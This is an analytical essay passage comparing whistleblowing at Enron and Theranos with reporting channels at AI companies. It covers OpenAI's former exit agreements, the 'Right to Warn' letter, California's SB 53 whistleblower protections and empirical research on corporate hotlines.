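In October 2001, Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins, gave the energy company a written report that set out its findings on each of an employee's allegations. OpenAI seems never to have received a report of this kind from WilmerHale. Vinson & Elkins advised against a wider investigation, and Enron filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the report. It had begun that year as the seventh-largest company in America, according to the SEC Historical Society.

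Sherron Watkins, the Enron employee, had written to the chief executive in August. At Theranos, staff warned the chief executive in 2014 that the company's blood-testing machine was unreliable, and she dismissed the warning. Federal inspectors confirmed much of what the staff had said the following year. In both companies a warning quickly reached the chief executive, so the two cases are mainly evidence about what happens after that.

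### What Sherron Watkins found at Enron

In June 2001, Watkins, an accountant, began working for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, reviewing assets the company might sell. Enron had hedged several of them with entities called Raptors, which belonged to a partnership that Fastow ran. A hedge is a contract in which another party covers the loss if an asset falls in price. But the Raptors relied on Enron's own shares to pay, so if the assets and the shares both fell, Enron's shareholders would bear the loss. In 2000, Enron had reported $500 million of revenue from these contracts, which offset a loss of the same size. By August 2001, the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million, according to Watkins's sworn testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002).

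Colleagues explained all this to her without apparent concern. "It was very common knowledge," she told Congress. "It wasn't hidden." They knew the facts but assumed some accounting rule allowed the arrangement. When she took her worries to Rex Rogers, a lawyer at Enron, he asked how she could possibly be right when Vinson & Elkins and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved it. Ruth and Daniel were told of approvals that did not exist, and one question to the committee or the lawyers would have revealed that. Enron's approvals were real, so asking about them only made the scheme look safer.

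The board had also set up checks on Fastow. In 1999, it twice waived the company's code of ethics so that he could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The second time, it required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to review each deal. Staff filled in an approval sheet for every transaction, with a checklist that covered whether the terms were fair. Vinson & Elkins found that staff had generally followed the procedure (report reprinted in Baird and Picker, 2002, *Understanding Enron's Transactions II*).

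However, Fastow reviewed the performance of some of the people who negotiated against his partnership, and his reviews affected their pay. Jeffrey McMahon, then Enron's treasurer, raised this with Fastow and with Jeffrey Skilling, who became chief executive in 2001. They had not resolved it when McMahon moved to another job. This comes close to capture by an individual, because Fastow had power over the people who were responsible for the decisions on paper, and the complete paperwork made that harder to see.

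Watkins was afraid to confront Skilling or Fastow because she expected to lose her job. When Skilling suddenly resigned on August 14, Kenneth Lay, the chairman, took over as chief executive, and Watkins sent him an anonymous letter. Two days later, Lay told an all-staff meeting that anyone with concerns about Enron should come forward, and Watkins showed her letter to the head of human resources. On August 22, she gave Lay seven pages of memos and talked to him for about half an hour. He winced at a line in which a manager called Enron a crooked company and promised to look into her concerns.

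### The review by Enron's own lawyers

Watkins had asked that Vinson & Elkins not investigate, because it had approved many of the deals with Fastow's partnerships. Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, chose the firm anyway. He and the lawyers agreed not to second-guess Andersen's accounting advice or analyse every transaction. They would ask only whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a broader inquiry. But her complaint was that the accounting was wrong, so the review left out the main question. It also excluded former employees.

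For example, the report covers a rumour, passed on by Watkins, that Fastow's partnership had received a fee large enough to recover its whole investment in the Raptors. She admitted that she had no first-hand knowledge of this, as Sutskever later admitted about much of his memo. Fastow and the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, told the lawyers that the fees were far too small, but that the first transaction in each Raptor had already paid the partnership at least as much as it had put in. The rumour was therefore wrong about the fee but right that the supposed outside investor had got its money back. The lawyers recorded this explanation, noted that Andersen was comfortable with it, and did not pursue it. Fastow and Causey both later pleaded guilty to crimes at Enron.

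Max Hendrick, a Vinson & Elkins partner, defended the review at the criminal trial of Skilling and Lay. He testified that office gossip and footnotes in financial reports had fuelled many of Watkins's concerns, as Graczyk reported in *Outside law firm probed complaints*. This was true of some, but she had also given Lay an analysis of the Raptors' finances that investigators could have checked. A committee of Enron's board later examined the transactions, and its early 2002 report supported her analysis.

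Enron was also considering what to do with Watkins. Two days after she met Lay, Carl Jordan of Vinson & Elkins emailed an Enron lawyer advice the lawyer had requested, including a summary of the risks of dismissing employees who report improper accounting. *Confidential Employee Matter* (Jordan, 2001) said that Texas law did not then protect corporate whistleblowers, but warned that a dismissal could lead to a lawsuit that gave the other side access to Enron's financial records, or prompt the employee to go to a government agency. Jordan also recommended giving Watkins a comparable job, keeping her report confidential, and telling the people she had accused not to treat her badly.

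Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House committee, told Fox News, in *Enron got advice on how to deal with inquisitive employees*, that Enron had been asking what would happen if it fired Watkins. That is accurate but incomplete, because Jordan gave at least as much advice on keeping her safely employed. The stronger evidence of a threat is Watkins's testimony that the head of human resources told her Fastow wanted her fired and her computer seized. Enron let her copy her files before giving Fastow the computer, and moved her to another department. Hendrick testified that his firm had found no evidence that the company sought retaliation.

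On October 16, the day after the lawyers' report was dated, Enron announced a large quarterly loss and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. The Wall Street Journal then reported on Fastow's partnerships, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began asking questions. Watkins met Lay twice more in late October and urged him to correct two years of accounts. But lenders and trading partners were losing confidence in Enron, and it filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

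Congressional investigators found Watkins's letter to Lay among thousands of documents, as PBS NewsHour reported in *Enron Memo Warned of Financial Troubles* (2002). A spokesman for the House committee called it "the first real smoking gun", according to Rediff. The letter proved that Lay had received a warning, but there is little sign that it changed when Enron collapsed. In 2006, a jury convicted Lay of fraud, partly over public statements he made in the months after her warning. A judge vacated the conviction because Lay died before he could appeal.

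### The shredding at Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen's own files were also at risk. On October 23, 2001, after the firm learned of the SEC's inquiry, its lead partner on the Enron account told his team to follow the firm's document retention policy. Staff then shredded paper and deleted emails on a large scale. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, which ended its work auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. Prosecutors had used a law against persuading others to destroy documents. American law had no clear offence for someone who shredded their own papers before an official investigation began.

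Watkins's warning survived partly because it existed in several places. She had copies, and James Hecker, an Andersen partner she had consulted, wrote a memo about the matter for the firm's files on August 21.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires a listed company's audit committee, the independent directors who oversee its accounts, to have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to complain confidentially and anonymously. The committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. Watkins could have used such a procedure to reach directors without going through Lay, and the directors could have chosen a law firm that had not approved the deals. But the Act doesn't guarantee that directors will investigate well.

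The Act also bans publicly traded companies from dismissing, demoting or harassing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or certain other federal frauds. The ban covers reports to a supervisor as well as to a federal agency or Congress, so it would have protected Watkins when she spoke to Lay. An employee who wins a retaliation case can get their job back with lost pay. Under a separate criminal provision, which isn't limited to public companies, retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal crime is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

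The new offence carries up to 20 years in prison for anyone who destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started. Unlike the audit committee rule, it applies to private companies too. It requires proof of intent, so a company that routinely deletes messages for ordinary reasons doesn't commit this crime.

The Act's main limitation for staff at an AI company is that its complaint procedure covers only accounting and its ban on retaliation covers only fraud. If Ruth reported that a model had not been given its safety review, she would probably need to connect this to a covered fraud to be protected, for instance by showing that her company had told shareholders it reviewed every model. She would also need to work for a public company or, in some cases, one of its contractors. Theranos was private, so its staff had no such protection.

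### Control at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed it could run fast, accurate tests on a drop of blood from a finger. Its own machine, the Edison, ran only twelve kinds of test, and the company used other manufacturers' machines for the rest, as Judge Nguyen (2025) explains in *USA v. Holmes*, the appeals court opinion upholding her conviction. Employees testified that the Edison kept failing quality-control checks. They had raised this with Holmes and Ramesh Balwani, the company's president and her romantic partner, who dismissed their concerns or blamed something else.

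Holmes also held most of the shareholder votes, so directors who turned against her could expect her to replace them. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors at least had enough votes to dismiss Altman. Holmes gave up her majority in 2018, when she settled charges described in the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). She neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to KQED.

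Federal rules make a laboratory's director responsible for the quality of its results. Adam Rosendorff held that post at Theranos from April 2013. He raised concerns about the Edison with Holmes and Balwani, and resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressured to vouch for results he didn't trust. His replacement was Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, who visited the laboratory twice and worked for Theranos for about ten hours that year, according to the prosecution's *Answering Brief* (2023) in Holmes's appeal. An AI company's chief executive could similarly weaken a safety committee by filling it with people too busy to attend.

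Secrecy made it harder for staff to compare what they knew. In a 2012 exchange, *trade secret policy* (Doyle, 2012), Holmes asked a colleague, David Doyle, to draft a policy highlighting extra confidentiality procedures "even inside a given team". The request concerned methods that Theranos did not plan to patent, which is a legitimate reason for secrecy. But former employees told the journalist John Carreyrou, for his book *Bad Blood*, that management discouraged teams from discussing their work with each other. If a chemist and an engineer can't discuss a faulty machine, each may think the fault lies in their own part of it.

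Tyler Shultz, a young research engineer, emailed Holmes in 2014 about failed quality-control checks and other practices in the laboratory. Balwani sent a "blistering" reply that belittled his grasp of mathematics, according to Dark Daily, and Shultz soon quit. He also complained anonymously to New York officials who ran a programme to check laboratories' accuracy, and warned his grandfather George Shultz, a former Secretary of State on Theranos's board (Longreads, *Theranos whistleblower shook the company and his family*, 2016). Few junior employees have such direct access to a director, but his warning mainly strained the family.

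Holmes told the jury that she had believed in the technology, but prosecutors produced private texts in which she and Balwani called the laboratory a "disaster zone". If she already knew how bad the laboratory was, a clearer memo from Shultz would not have helped, because his warning went to the person he was complaining about.

In the spring of 2015, Carreyrou, then at The Wall Street Journal, began investigating the company. By May, Holmes and Balwani had identified Shultz, Rosendorff and Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker, as his likely sources, and the company's lawyers threatened to sue. Shultz and Cheung had signed confidentiality agreements, so talking to a reporter was legally risky even if what they said was true. Holmes admitted at trial she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it.

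### Erika Cheung's letter and the inspection

Cheung tested patients' samples on the Edison from October 2013 until April 2014. In September 2015, she wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories. CMS inspectors arrived unannounced that month. Cheung later testified that Theranos had gone to "extreme lengths" to hide what was happening in its laboratory, according to Dark Daily.

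Inspectors had also visited in 2013, but prosecutors say Holmes had them led along a route that passed only other companies' machines. A regulator, like a board, can end up relying on what management tells it unless someone familiar with the site tells it where to look.

Cheung's letter probably contributed to the 2015 inspection, and is often credited with causing it, but the evidence doesn't establish how much it mattered. In *Proposed Sanctions*, CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", which suggests that it was also meant to renew the laboratory's certificate. Theranos later mentioned an alleged complaint to CMS about deleted quality-control data, but it isn't clear whether this was Cheung's. Carreyrou's questions had also been circulating for months.

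The inspectors concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy", and CMS sent Theranos a 121-page report in January 2016. In a March 2016 statement that Balwani circulated, Theranos said the problems lay in how it had used some of its technologies, not in the technologies themselves. Theranos also pointed out that CMS had made no finding on an allegation that the company had cheated in proficiency tests.

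Theranos's new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, found the Edison "unsuitable for clinical use". That March, Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 patient results the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. Holmes conceded at trial that the inspection had proved Cheung and Shultz right about quality control.

The Journal published Carreyrou's article on October 15, 2015, after the inspection had begun. Several witnesses called the article pivotal to their understanding of what the device could do. Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered the tests in its stores, threatened to leave the partnership and complained that it was learning about problems from the media. When Holmes suggested what prosecutors describe as further deception of Walgreens, Balwani texted back: "Bad idea. At this point they know." Theranos could no longer tell each partner a different story, because they had all read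 the same article.

The article didn't convince everyone. On November 1, Theranos director James Mattis, a retired general, emailed Holmes to praise her rebuttal as "a strong package" and offered to look for any claims she had not yet answered (Holmes and Mattis, 2015). The press also can't take full credit for protecting patients. Theranos had stopped using the Edison by July, before the article or the inspection, though Carreyrou's questions may already have worried its leaders. The company voided test results later, and Das testified that federal rules required it to do so.

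### Where each chain broke

| Link | Enron | Theranos |
|---|---|---|
| Someone records the fact | Watkins, in August 2001 | Shultz in 2014, Cheung in 2015 |
| The record survives | Yes, though Andersen shredded many of its own papers | Emails and texts did, but a laboratory database did not |
| It reaches someone with power to act | Lay, within days | Holmes in 2014, and the federal regulator in 2015 |
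| That person believes it | Lay relied on lawyers who had approved the deals | Holmes dismissed it, but inspectors checked for themselves |
| Enough others back the action | Lay took no action that others could back | CMS had legal powers of its own, and Walgreens turned against Theranos after the article |

At Enron, the fourth link failed. Lay received the warning while the company was still solvent on paper, but he gave it to investigators who had a reason to doubt it and no permission to examine the accounts. A different investigator might not have saved Enron, since the Raptors' losses were already real, but could have told shareholders and employees the truth some weeks earlier.

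At Theranos, warnings inside the company failed because Holmes controlled what happened to them. A warning worked when a former junior employee sent it to an outside regulator, CMS. The inspectors didn't have to choose between her word and Holmes's, because they could read the laboratory's quality-control records and see which checks had failed. Staff had made those records as part of their routine work, and they were stronger evidence than any memo. A board could get some of the same benefit by sending its own testers into the laboratory unannounced.

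A more serious record-keeping failure came later, when a grand jury demanded a working copy of the database that, according to Holmes, contained all of Theranos's patient results and quality-control data. Theranos handed over a copy that investigators couldn't open and, four days later, took the original out of service, making the data impossible to retrieve. The trial court blamed the deliberate actions of third parties, including Theranos's lawyers. Holmes had argued that the lost data might have helped her, but the court thought this was speculative. Destroying a record can remove evidence that an accused executive needs for a defence, as well as evidence that accusers need.

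### How far the comparison goes

Enron and Theranos both involved fraud under settled law, and outsiders could check many of the important facts. At Enron, one factual question was whether a third party or the company's shareholders would bear the $700 million loss in the Raptors, Enron's hedging vehicles. At Theranos, lab director Kingshuk Das told Elizabeth Holmes that the company's Edison device was reporting prostate results for women that should appear only in men. No comparable check can settle whether an AI model is safe enough to release, and releasing it may break only the company's own rules, not the law.

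Even at Theranos, the law protected investors better than it protected patients. The jury convicted Holmes on four counts concerning investors, acquitted her on the four patient counts it considered, and could not agree on three others. Nguyen's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which the appeals court issued that December, still upheld the convictions. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those about patients.

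The comparison works better for questions of procedure, because someone can quickly check whether the safety committee reviewed a model, while how dangerous the model is may be a matter of judgment. An AI employee who suspects that an executive has taken control of safety decisions would therefore be wise to record who was supposed to approve the release and what they were told, as well as why the model seems unsafe.

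Scandals can also make warnings look less effective than they are, because only the warnings that fail end in scandal. Suppose staff at each of 100 companies write a warning about an executive who is taking over decisions that belong to others. At 60 companies, someone reads the warning and quietly stops the takeover. At the other 40, the warning fails, and 20 of those cases eventually become public. Anyone who studies only the public cases will find 20 failed warnings and may conclude that warnings are useless, although 60% of them worked.

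Now suppose that warnings work in only 10 of the 100 companies, and that 20 of the 90 failures become public. The public would again see 20 scandals, each with an ignored warning. Enron and Theranos can therefore help explain how warnings fail, but not how often they do.

Failures that stay hidden may also differ in kind from these two. Enron ran out of money, and Theranos sold tests that other laboratories could repeat, so both were likely to be found out eventually. If an executive bypasses a safety review and no accident follows, there may never be an investigation, and any colleague who objected may have moved to another job.

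Successful interventions are just as hard to find. By Murati's account, she kept GPT-4 Turbo's review from being skipped, but the public learned of this only because Musk sued OpenAI over something else.

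## Reporting channels at AI companies and California's SB 53

When Murati doubted what Altman had told her about GPT-4 Turbo, she was senior enough to send the model for review herself. Most employees would have had to report the problem to someone else and hope they acted on it. A whistleblower channel is a set route for reporting wrongdoing to someone inside the organisation or to an outside body such as a regulator. In early 2024, American law gave AI employees little protection if they used one to warn about safety, and people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason to say nothing.

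### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

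Kelsey Piper, who broke the story in Vox, reported that the agreement even barred people from acknowledging it existed. This made it harder for former employees to act together. If a former colleague never criticised OpenAI, others couldn't tell whether she was content or had signed away the right to complain, so they couldn't estimate how many people would speak up if they were free to.

Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then reported that Altman had signed company documents from 2023 that contained similar powers, though he may not have noticed the terms. OpenAI removed the provision after the press coverage and released most former employees from their promises.

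PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that in July 2024 the Washington Post obtained a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the SEC. The letter alleged that the company's agreements required workers to waive their right to whistleblower awards and could have penalised them for raising concerns with federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Senator Chuck Grassley still wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stifling reports to the government (Grassley, 2024).

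### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated", as LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

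- not to use contracts to stop people criticising the company over risks, or punish critics by withholding vested equity
- to give current and former employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let them raise concerns about risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

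The last two commitments can matter when a company denies that anything happened. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Warren and Representative Trahan. Microsoft at first denied this, but changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters asked questions.

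The fourth commitment is also the most open to abuse. An employee who wrongly believes the internal process has failed could publish details that help criminals misuse a model or help a competitor copy it. A company has a legitimate interest in preventing that, even when it also has worse reasons for silencing critics.

### Who may report what under SB 53

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), experts advising California's governor recommended clear whistleblower protections. Three months later, the governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. Its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026.

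SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or have started to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, public information in January 2026 was enough to identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies have probably qualified since, as models and revenues have grown.

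What an employee may report depends on their job. "Covered employees" may report certain dangers even if the company has broken no law. These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing a death after its developer loses control of it, or someone stealing a model and causing harm. LawAI thinks that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. An engineer who runs the servers that hold a model might therefore be covered when the researcher who trained it might not be.

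The danger has to be specific and substantial, and it has to come from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm also has to happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
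- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify under SB 53's definition, and neither would a cyberattack that a person told the model to carry out, whatever its scale. The second gap matters for capture by an individual because a chief executive who uses AI to seize power is directing the system, so an employee's warning about this may fall outside the definition.

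An older section of California's Labor Code protects all employees who report breaches of the law, including breaches of SB 53. Contractors have neither this protection nor SB 53's own, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts of SB 53 covered them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

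SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected report. A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. For breaches, the older law also protects reports to other government agencies. Neither law expressly protects someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent, so SB 53 does little to meet the last two demands in the "Right to Warn" letter.

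SB 53 goes further on contracts by barring frontier developers from entering into or enforcing agreements that prevent protected reports. An employer therefore can't cancel these rights with a broad confidentiality or non-disparagement clause, as OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* explains. A promise that forbids only public criticism might still be valid under the law.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

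Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

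These updates could help directors connect separate complaints. If Ruth reported the false claim about the committee and Daniel reported the false claim about the lawyers, the directors might see both in the same quarterly summary. An information escrow is partly meant to connect complaints too, but here the company can investigate the first complaint without waiting for a second.

But a report that arrives at a random point in the quarter could wait about six weeks on average before the company has to show it to the directors, and Ruth and Daniel have only until Friday. A company can share urgent reports sooner, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

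Covered employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the report discloses a qualifying danger or breach. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion may therefore be able to report it without being protected. LawAI also notes that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, and that SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying.

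An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden matters because employers and employees often disagree about the reason for a dismissal, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

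A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, for example to keep her in her job, and the order stays in effect during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue one, the judge must consider how the retaliation might discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The threshold game supports this rule, because dismissing two of the ten objectors silenced the other eight.

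A company that wanted to silence someone like Kokotajlo would have less to fear from government fines than from a lawsuit and bad publicity. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million for breaching SB 53's safety rules. That $10,000 is 0.5% of the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose.

### A lie about a safety review

Suppose Ruth works in California for a large frontier developer that plans to release a new frontier model on Friday. The model shows no sign of unusual danger. The chief executive told her that the safety committee had waived its review, but she learns that it never did. Would SB 53 protect her if she reported the lie?

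She can't rely on the rule about catastrophic dangers, but she doesn't need such a danger if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. If it promises that the committee will review every new model, releasing one without that review is a breach, even if the model turns out to be safe.

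It would be harder to base a claim on the lie itself. SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban isn't expressly limited to public statements, but a court might doubt that a chief executive who deceives an employee in private is speaking for the company. The company could even argue that it was also a victim of the deception.

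Ruth's position would be much stronger once the company published something false. When a large developer releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. If the summary falsely stated that the committee had reviewed the model, Ruth could report it. SB 53 makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An employee who wrote the summary might honestly have believed the chief executive, but the company would struggle to rely on the exception if a court treated the chief executive's knowledge as its own.

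SB 53 also may not protect Ruth if she reports the plan on Wednesday, because it covers reports that the company "has violated" the law, and the model has not gone out yet. The older Labor Code section may help, because it also protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break the law. Before Friday, Ruth might be safer refusing to hand over the model than reporting the plan.

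| What Ruth can show | Would the law protect her? |
|---|---|
| The company released the model without a review that its published framework requires | Probably |
| The company published a false claim that the committee had reviewed the model | Probably |
| Only an unpublished internal rule required the review, and the company made no public claim about it | Probably not |
| The chief executive lied to her, but the release hasn't happened | Uncertain for a report, stronger for a refusal to take part |
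| Any of these, but she tells only a journalist | Not expressly |

Her legal protection also depends on whom she tells. The attorney general clearly qualifies, and so does her manager. Directors probably have authority over every employee, but an outside committee may not, especially if it belongs to a separate organisation, as OpenAI's does. Telling Daniel would be protected only if he had authority to investigate or correct the problem. The open email would help ten colleagues act together, but it is legally riskier than ten separate reports to the attorney general.

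Whether Ruth has a breach to report depends largely on how precisely the company wrote its framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 12 companies they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. They also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. If a framework says only that the company may seek a review, skipping the review is not a breach. SB 53 may encourage vague wording, because a company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law.

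### Protection in Europe and in federal law

Since August 2026, a 2019 European Union whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to Longterm Wiki. The directive covers contractors, former staff and directors as well as employees. Employers with at least 50 workers need an internal channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities didn't act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent.

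Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, so an engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't use it against an American employer. Someone in Ruth's position in Paris would still need to connect the lie to a breach of the AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and can be fined for giving regulators misleading information. If the company had told the EU's AI Office that its committee reviewed every model, a report that this was false would have a good chance of qualifying. A report of a lie told only inside the company would be less likely to qualify.

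The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. In May 2025, Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate with support from both parties. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Also in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, and in August they were still urging Congress to pass it.

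The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would also cover former employees and independent contractors, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double the lost pay. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the bill should also expressly ban companies from taking back equity in retaliation, because a court might otherwise treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value.

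The bill is broad, but it might do less for Ruth than SB 53 would. Her model isn't especially dangerous, and lying to a colleague about a committee's review doesn't obviously break a federal law. SB 53 covers some cases like hers because it makes a company's published safety promises enforceable.

Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, could weaken SB 53's protections. This discussion draft from two members of the House of Representatives would ban retaliation against employees who report breaches of federal AI laws. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the draft would not require the anonymous channel or the notice of employees' rights that California requires. The draft would also block states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum names SB 53 among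 the laws this would probably affect most. In July 2026, the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

### Do reporting channels work?

Employees expose a good deal of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of the revelations, auditors for about 10% and the SEC for about 7%. Industry regulators and the media each accounted for about the same share as auditors or slightly more.

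Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. That figure is probably too high for whistleblowers in general, because some of these employees may have had other disputes with their employers, and people who suffered no retaliation had less reason to become publicly known.

Financial rewards seem to lead more employees to report wrongdoing. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often sue and keep part of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were less available. Health care fraud may also be easier for staff to notice, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal act would pay whistleblowers. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower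 Protection Act* notes that AI employees may be able to use the rules for financial whistleblowers if a company breaks securities law, for instance by misleading investors about its technology.

For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million internal reports from a company that runs hotlines for American public companies. Companies whose volume of reports was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average volume and a fairly high one, had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements.

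This finding gives executives a reason to doubt that few hotline reports mean a company is well run, but it doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Suppose that half of all companies have managers who listen to staff. Each of these companies gets 20 reports a year and, because its managers are also careful in other ways, faces only two lawsuits. Each of the other companies gets five reports and faces four lawsuits. Companies with more reports would then have fewer lawsuits even if no report had ever prevented one. Stubben and Welch accounted for many differences between companies, but good management is hard to measure. The best test would be to introduce better reporting channels at randomly chosen companies and track what happened.

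For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about possible misconduct. At about a fifth of them, he met an obstacle that would have hindered someone making a report. Because he tried the hotlines himself, the result doesn't depend on what companies say about them. But he tested whether a person could get through, which is a much easier standard to meet than investigating the chief executive fairly.

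None of the three studies covers a case that closely resembles a bypassed AI safety review. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of SB 53 whistleblower reports, with names removed. These summaries should at least show how many people use the law.

### What AI companies publish

In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees at AI companies, began asking the largest companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Five of the six companies it asked didn't publish them, according to *Call on AI Companies*. The Information reported that one company, which it didn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

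At first, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies with a public whistleblowing policy, which it published in October 2024. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said its policy was not public but that it expected to share more soon, while Google cited its public code of conduct and several internal policies. Anthropic later published its policy, leaving four of the six without a public one, according to AIWI.

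OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded. The revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives AI safety concerns their own category, separate from misconduct, and invites staff to report behaviour even if they aren't sure it counts as misconduct. The revised policy covers more than SB 53 does and would easily cover Ruth's complaint. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had advised OpenAI on what to change, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

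In 2025, Anthropic promised in its published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that any non-disparagement clause it used would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed, so former employees would at least know why a colleague was silent. This commitment contrasts sharply with OpenAI's old exit agreements.

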